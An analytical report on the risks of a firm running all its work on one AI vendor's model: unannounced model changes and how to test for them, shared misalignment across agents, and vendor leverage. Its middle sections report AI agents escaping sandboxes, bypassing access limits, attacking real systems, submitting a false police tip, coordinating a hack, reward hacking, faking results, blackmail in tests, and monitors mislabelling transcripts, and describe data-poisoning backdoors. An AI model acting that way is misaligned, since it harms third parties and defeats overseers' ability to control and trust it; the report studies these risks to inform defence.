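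The change of 26 March contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working but had less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find it and fixed it on 10 April.

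The last change, on 16 April, was a line in the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in its final answer. Weeks of testing had found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic also ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code from March. When given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is weak evidence, but it suggests that a newer model can sometimes find bugs that an older model from the same family misses.

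### Retirement of a version

Vendors also change models deliberately, by retiring old versions. A government order can remove a model without warning, but a vendor normally announces a retirement date. After that date, requests for the old version fail or go to a newer one, so every application that uses the old version has to move by the same deadline. If each application takes a month to adapt, which would not be unusual by VentureBeat's figures, a team that adapts ten of them one at a time needs ten months.

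A firm can delay changing versions until the deadline, but the old version's behaviour may still change in the meantime. The word limits that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 in April 2026 also applied to Opus 4.6, whose score fell by the same 3%. Firms can also change version unintentionally if their software is set to use a vendor's latest model rather than a numbered one.

### What a firm can see from outside

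A customer can see the model's answers, error messages, response times and bills, but it cannot inspect the vendor's router or chips. It can also read the vendor's status page, though status pages often report problems late. On 3 September, reports of problems rose on Downdetector before the vendor's status page showed them.

Simple automatic checks can miss even an obvious failure. In *Google Gemini outage analysis* (2026), the monitoring company ThousandEyes reports that it could still reach Google's servers without delay when Gemini's chatbot stopped replying to some users on 10 June 2026. To detect such a failure, a check has to ask the model a question and examine the answer.

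A silent failure can show up in bills and activity logs. The bug of March 2026 made Claude Code reprocess text it would normally have stored, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) covers an outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions in which the decline was also visible.

The most direct way to detect an unannounced change is to give the model the same test at regular intervals. A firm picks tasks from its own work with answers it can check, and fixes the model version, prompt and settings. It runs the test several times to learn how much the score normally varies, then repeats it daily or weekly and investigates any score outside that range. When the vendor retires a version, the firm can use the same test on the new one before adopting it.

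Such tests can be cheap. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, put identical prompts to dozens of models for a few dollars or less per model. A program scored the simplest replies by exact match. For coding agents, it compared the agent's changes to the files with its report of them. Parikh compared different releases, so the work doesn't show that these tests would have caught the faults of 2025. The surrounding product also made a difference. When a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the conflict in three of six replies in Google's coding tool, and in all six in another tool. Six replies is a tiny sample, but a firm should still run its tests through the product its staff use.

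Detecting a smaller drop in a model's performance takes more test tasks. If a model normally completes 80% of tasks, a firm comparing two runs needs about 135 tasks in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall to 77%, it needs about 2,900 in each. Using the same tasks in both runs lowers these numbers if the model tends to pass and fail the same ones each time. With sticky routing, a test that runs in one session may reach only healthy servers or only faulty ones, so it is safer to spread the tasks over many sessions and accounts.

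A set of short tasks would still have missed the March 2026 fault, which began deleting the agent's reasoning only after a session had been idle for an hour. To catch such faults, a firm also has to monitor real work, for instance by tracking how many of the agent's code changes the firm's programmers reject each week.

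## Misbehaviour in a model that a whole firm uses

A model can be good at its work and still act against its users' wishes, for example by faking a result or using a password without permission. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues or permits things that its developers and users did not intend. A firm that runs all its tools on a misaligned model has an alignment monoculture, in which every tool shares the same fault in what the model learned to pursue or permit.

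The argument that this is dangerous has four premises:

1. Training can give a model a harmful disposition, meaning a tendency to do harm in certain circumstances.
2. Every instance (running copy) of that model version then has the disposition.
3. The circumstances that trigger it can arise in many of the firm's tasks at once.
4. The firm's own checks run on the same model, so they may miss or excuse what it does.

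If all four premises are true, many of a firm's agents could misbehave together, and the firm might find out late. The evidence is good for the first two but much weaker for the third. Whether the fourth is true depends on how a firm sets up its checks.

### How training can go wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for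 sycophancy and released the update anyway.

More recent evidence concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for doing well. Developers call each task and its scoring an environment. In a badly built environment, the model can earn the reward by cheating, or "reward hacking". According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In the spring the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged for repair more than 10% of those in use.

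Anthropic also trained a model of the Opus class without such precautions, on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that the training caused the behaviour.

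The public models did much better in the same experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that released models have dispositions this bad. Vendors can also remove a disposition once they know about it. Claude resorted to blackmail in some earlier tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this to internet text portraying AI as evil and says its newer models no longer do it. But vendors can miss problems. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left the flawed environments in use for longer. Customers don't see this process and have to trust that the vendor caught the serious cases.

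### Planted faults

An outsider can also create a disposition deliberately by slipping examples into a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. If the model then behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a name or phrase, it has a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The larger models were therefore no harder to poison, contrary to the natural assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are much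 larger than 13 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a frontier model do something subtle and harmful.

Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* by fine-tuning small open-weight models. They told one model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. Models that start from the same weights can pass on traits through unrelated data, but a copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

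In their explanation, training can link the trait to either the task (continuing a list of numbers) or the trigger (the name Michael). The two always occur together in the poisoned lists, and training tends to link the trait to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the trait never appears. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which makes Michael the better predictor of the trait, and the name can come up in any conversation.

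A harmful trait showed the same pattern more weakly. In this experiment's poisoned examples, a model gamed its tests when instructed to get past the grader. A model fine-tuned only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, that rate rose to 15.7%, but the rate under an ordinary instruction did not rise.

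This matters to a firm that fine-tunes one model on examples from several departments. Each department's data could pass a test alone, but the combined data could still give the model a backdoor, which every tool running on that model would then have. The effect does not always occur. One of the small models learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone when it had 100,000 of them, so a test of the poisoned data would have revealed the problem.

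### What the instances of one version share

Instances of one version share their weights, and so their dispositions, but they do not all act alike. In one test, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, all with identical weights, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

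A disposition that appears 21% of the time can still cause many failures at once. If something triggered it in 200 agents on the same day, and each agent then acted independently, about 42 would misbehave. If it were triggered in one agent a day for 200 days, the expected total would be the same, but the first incident would come after about five days on average, and the firm could then stop the rest. The danger of a shared disposition therefore depends heavily on whether it is triggered in many agents at once.

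A new model version can change how every agent in a firm behaves. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A firm that made this upgrade would presumably have improved the behaviour of all its agents in a day, which is an advantage of using one model. The 2025 GPT-4o update spread worse behaviour just as quickly.

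The improvement may be smaller in real use than in the test, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave less well at work. Mythos 5.2 more often raised the possibility that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

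### When one trigger reaches many tasks

Anthropic runs much of its own work on Claude, so its incident reports give an idea of what a dependent firm might see. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of incident:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
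- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

In most cases Claude met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping, so the same tendency seems to have appeared in several kinds of task. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

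These incidents were scattered, but a single event could set off the same tendency in many places at once. Anthropic warns evaluators that agents often look for other ways to finish a task that they cannot complete as intended. If a firm's document store went down, hundreds of agents could become unable to complete their tasks in the same minute. Each would have to stop or find a way around the outage, which could turn what is normally a nuisance into a security problem.

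A shared mistake in their environment has already affected several versions of Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The partner had built all four evaluations. The models involved were Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes. Replacing one version with another might not have helped, because part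 of the common cause lay outside the model.

These incidents are also the best evidence against the third premise, because they depended so much on context. The models were running without their usual safeguards and had been told to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Each incident involved a single instance that did not try to coordinate with others, and in some cases the model tried to stop the task. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from research, testing and training, and found no other case as serious.

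The closest recorded case to a simultaneous failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hundreds of agents can therefore misbehave together for days. But these agents were all trying to get past the same hacking evaluation and were in contact with one another. In the predicted kind of firm-wide failure, agents in coding, support and finance would go wrong together without any contact.

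No public report seems to describe a failure like that. This is only mildly reassuring, since firm-wide deployments such as KPMG's are months old and a firm that had such a failure would have little reason to announce it. Individual cases of misbehaviour are fairly common. According to The Decoder, a METR report with contributions from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some of the agents fabricated results, which could happen in almost any office task.

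### When the checks run on the same model

A reviewer that tends to miss the same faults as the worker adds little protection, as the joint-miss formula showed. A misaligned reviewer could be worse, because it might notice a problem and let it pass. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic lists protecting another model and shaping an evaluation among the possible motives of such agents. A monitor that mislabelled transcripts would be worse than none, because the firm would believe it had checked them.

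Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes context-dependent severe misalignment, which appears only in certain situations, from pervasive severe misalignment, which appears in most. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely. But if it did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for the context-dependent kind. Such a difference would follow from the fourth premise, because a pervasively misaligned model is probably also misaligned when it acts as a monitor. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

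However, a model can often recognise misconduct that it would itself commit. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its test of Mythos 5 for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet the model often answered that attacking would be harmful when the institute asked it about the attack separately. A second instance asked only to judge the first one's actions might well have objected.

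Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also relied on Claude to check Claude. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This review found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number, and nobody knows how many others a reviewer with the same dispositions as the model it was checking would have missed. An earlier search by AI agents had overlooked a whole set of transcripts with internet access, including one from the four incidents. Anthropic came across the set in August while gathering material for METR.

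Firms can also weaken the fourth premise without buying a second model. Network blocks, limits on what each agent's account may do, and tests with known answers don't depend on any model's judgement. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to block internet access by default, to state in every prompt what was out of bounds, and to have a monitor stop any run that went out of bounds. The monitor could be a model or a fixed set of rules.

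### Why agents in a team check less

Even a well-aligned model can act less safely when a firm splits the work among many copies of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model.

In one experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

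Either a single agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight coders. The teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, so its team missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and five or less for the two weakest models. More capable models do not always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

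Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each coder worked on its own part, and the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient data, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When an agent did see a failure, it was more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

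To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had tested the whole program, whether any had discovered harm, and whether any had tried to fix it. They then compared runs that matched on all three. The table shows the gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged across models, before and after this adjustment.

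| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. That figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

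The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what the finished program had to achieve. It hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but seems to have made each of them more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy. In another experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and an independent ethics lead had a similar effect.

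Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. This fits the fourth premise, because the reviewers ran on the same model as the coders. But Srinivasan and colleagues did not test reviewers from another vendor, and the weights alone can't explain why the teams did worse than single agents with the same weights. The failure may have had more to do with how the team divided responsibility, which a firm could try to fix by appointing a safety lead without changing its model.

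### How far Anthropic can rule out misalignment

Customers would worry less about misbehaviour if vendors could show that their models were safe. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

Their best guess was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

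The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says the company redacted nothing and the review process changed none of METR's conclusions. METR attributes the low risk to the model's limited capability, which should worry a firm that plans to keep upgrading. Each more capable version weakens that protection, so the firm will have to rely more on safeguards and alignment.

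Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests.

A customer's own tests can only rule out fairly frequent misbehaviour. If a firm runs 300 independent trials and sees no misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident that the true rate in those conditions is below about 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean more than 1,000 incidents a day at the volume of email that Claude sorts for Barclays. The firm also learns little from the trials about misbehaviour that depends on a trigger they did not include.

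## How dependency gives a vendor leverage

A vendor's leverage is its power to extract concessions by threatening to withhold or alter a model. It depends on the customer's alternatives. A firm that could switch to an equally good model overnight has little to fear from losing access, even if it now uses one model for everything.

### What a firm would concede to keep its model

Suppose a firm loses $100,000 for every day without its model and needs 120 days to switch to another. That is longer than the weeks per application reported in VentureBeat's survey, but shorter than the six months that most of IBM's executives expected for core systems. If the vendor threatens to cut the firm off immediately, the firm stands to lose $12 million, so it would be better off accepting any demand that costs less. If it has tested a substitute and can bring it in within five days, it stands to lose only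 $500,000, so the largest concession worth making falls in proportion to the migration time.

Notice also reduces leverage, because the firm can migrate while the old model still works:

Largest concession = daily loss × (days to migrate − days of notice)

If the notice is longer than the migration, the result is zero.

| Notice | 120 days to migrate | 5 days to migrate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | $500,000 |
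| 5 days | $11.5 million | $0 |
| 76 days | $4.4 million | $0 |

These figures are upper limits, because a vendor that carries out its threat loses the customer's payments, perhaps for good, and so may settle for much less. A firm that gives in should start building a substitute, or the vendor can make the same threat again next year.

The formula assumes the substitute is as good as the original. If the substitute is worse and this costs the firm $5,000 a day, that adds about $1.8 million over a year, more than the cost of the five-day interruption.

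A vendor has much less leverage when it raises its price than when it threatens a sudden cutoff, because the firm can keep using the old model while it moves to another. Suppose the migration takes 120 days and $2 million of engineering work, and the firm expects to need a model for three more years. If it stays, it pays the increase for all 1,095 days, and if it leaves, it pays the increase for 120 days plus the $2 million. Leaving is cheaper if the increase is more than about $2,050 a day, or $2.2 million over the three years. The same firm might pay nearly $12 million to avoid a sudden cutoff.

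### Chokepoints and surveillance

Political scientists have studied a similar kind of power between states. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can deny others access (the chokepoint effect) or read what passes through (the panopticon effect). SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, has been used in both ways. The US government searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the US and the EU.

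The chokepoint effect applies directly to model vendors, because a vendor that runs a model in its own data centre can stop answering a customer's requests. The surveillance effect applies less clearly. A vendor's servers have to process whatever a customer sends, including source code and contracts, but the agreement with the customer may limit what the vendor can store or look at. There seems to be no public case of a vendor using a customer's prompts to win a concession from that customer. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids both effects.

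Farrell and Newman were writing about governments, which can also use a vendor as a chokepoint. The US government did this in June 2026, when it forced the suspension of two Claude models. But vendors have also refused customers on their own initiative.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf makes a code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several vendors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity that Windsurf bought from it directly. Anthropic gave less than a week's notice, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough to meet demand. It removed direct access to these models for free users and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an alternative.

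Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Nobody had confirmed the purchase, and Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025).

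Windsurf also lost at least one customer. The American Bazaar reports that Ronald Mannak, a startup founder, moved to the rival editor Cursor, where the newer Claude 4 was easier to use. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and by 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Anthropic excludes Chinese-controlled firms

Before September 2025, Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That month it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from such countries, wherever the company operates. Some Chinese groups had been using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the law in these countries can force firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

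Anthropic also worried about distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. The ban could affect groups including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. An outside commentator in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

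The ban shows that a vendor can refuse a whole class of customers, but it isn't leverage in the strict sense. Anthropic did not offer to restore access if customers behaved better, and a subsidiary in Singapore can hardly change its parent company to keep its coding assistant.

### OpenAI and Cursor

The Cursor dispute is closer to an example of leverage, because it ended in a bargain. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November.

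OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It cites Twitter's breach of its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI, now also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Cursor handles a lot of code, debugging and review that could be valuable for training a rival model. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

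OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Its coding agent, Codex, competes with Cursor, and IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex. The stated reasons may also be true, but an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, and let Cursor keep its existing OpenAI models in the meantime. But it withheld future models, including Astra, which came out during the dispute. This puts little pressure on a customer at first, but more as its rivals adopt the new models.

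Cursor had good alternatives to OpenAI's models, as it also offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and many people on social media did not believe the figure. A share of traffic also doesn't show how much the work was worth or how many customers would leave over losing OpenAI's models.

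For some of Cursor's own customers the loss would have been larger. OpenAI published a help page with three ways to keep using its models inside Cursor:

- Developers could enter their own OpenAI API key and pay OpenAI's API prices.
- They could install the Codex extension.
- They could connect through a gateway or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock.

An API key or gateway would work only for chat and agents on the developer's own computer, not for autocomplete, automatic model selection, Cursor's cloud agents or its automations. A firm that had built overnight code maintenance on OpenAI models in Cursor's cloud would have had to choose another model or rebuild the work elsewhere, even though it had no part in the dispute.

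On 12 November, OpenAI extended access instead of ending it. On 2 December, the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, the agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, adds that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams.

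OpenAI seems to have obtained a real concession, since its complaint had been about outputs. How much SpaceX gave up is unclear without the contract. OpenAI also made a concession by supplying the model it had said it would withhold.

In all three cases the vendor objected to who owned the customer, or might soon own it. A bank or insurer that has no Chinese parent and does not compete with its vendor is probably at low risk of this kind of refusal, and is more likely to face a change in terms.

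### Limits, prices and data terms

Vendors can change what customers get for their money. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly usage limits to Claude Code subscriptions, a month after announcing them. The company expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, but those were the heaviest users, who presumably depended on the tool most.

Prices often change when a new version comes out. In November 2024 Anthropic launched Haiku 3.5 at four times the price of Haiku 3, after first saying that the price would stay the same. It said the new model's greater intelligence justified the increase. Customers could keep using the cheaper model only until Anthropic retired it, so retiring an old model can turn an optional upgrade into a price rise.

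A vendor's data terms can matter more than its price. Anthropic retains data from the use of Fable 5 for 30 days. A law firm that has promised its clients no supplier will store their files would have to renegotiate that promise or do without the model. If the firm's work already depended on Anthropic's best model, it would be under pressure to renegotiate.

None of these changes requires an explicit threat. The vendor announces new terms, and customers who have no quick way to leave accept them. Leverage is therefore hard to measure from outside, because a customer that accepts a change may be dependent or may simply not mind.

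### Who gets the newest model

A vendor can also give a new model to some firms and not others. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The aim was to let them use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

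The safety case for this restriction is strong, since a general release would also have helped attackers. But the restriction let Anthropic decide which firms could prepare first. A bank outside the programme lost nothing it already had, but it might have had to defend itself with weaker tools than a competitor in the programme.

The advantage was temporary, because in June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a smaller group. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic does not seem to have demanded anything unusual in return for early access. Still, a firm that hopes to be chosen for the next restricted release has a reason to stay on good terms with the vendor.

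### Control over how the model behaves

The vendor decides what its model will refuse, how it interprets unclear instructions and when it acts on its own judgement. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Model Spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI also removed much of the document's detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

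Many customers will probably welcome this, because an agent that understands the purpose of an instruction should need fewer corrections than one that follows it literally. But suppose an insurer has written its prompts for a model that follows them exactly. A later model with more discretion might handle an unusual claim differently, and the insurer would have had no say in the change. The revision alone did not alter any model, because a model's behaviour changes only when OpenAI trains or configures it differently. So the insurer would have to run its own tests to find out whether anything had changed.

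Customers may not be able to stay on the old model while they test the new one. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI automatically moved all Enterprise and Edu workspaces in ChatGPT to its newest models. Firms whose work relied on an earlier model could turn on access to some older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Vendors defend this control even against powerful customers. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", supplies its models only through the cloud, and does not provide versions without safety training. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also concerned the terms of military use.

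There is a good argument for leaving this control with vendors. If customers could remove any safeguard, the least careful customer would determine how the model could be used. But a firm with no substitute then has to accept the vendor's judgement about the firm's own work.

### What limits a vendor's power

Competition is the most direct limit on a vendor's leverage. Within hours of OpenAI's notice to Cursor, Anthropic said it would provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). But a rival's offer only helps a customer that can use it in time. Cursor already ran several vendors' models, while the firm in the worked example would still need 120 days to switch.

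Large customers can also have leverage over a vendor. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after a competitor bought it, although it had restricted Windsurf's access over the mere prospect of such a purchase. IDC suggests that Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computing capacity may explain the difference. This is plausible, since Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX, but neither company has confirmed it. Most customers have nothing comparable to withhold, though losing a rollout the size of KPMG's or PwC's would presumably hurt a vendor.

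Contracts can guarantee notice, fix prices and restrict the use of data. They can also protect the vendor, as the change-of-ownership clause did for OpenAI. The notice a customer gets may depend on the model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and any model early for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers can buy dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date.

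European rules on switching between cloud providers help customers who want to leave, but not customers whose provider drops them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

Reputation is harder to assess. Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", and other companies that build on OpenAI's models will have noticed the dispute. OpenAI called the decision "incredibly tough" and promised to help developers through the change, which suggests it cared how they saw it. But large firms still adopted Claude in the year after Anthropic cut off Windsurf. They may have judged, probably correctly, that a dispute about a rival's takeover had little to do with them.

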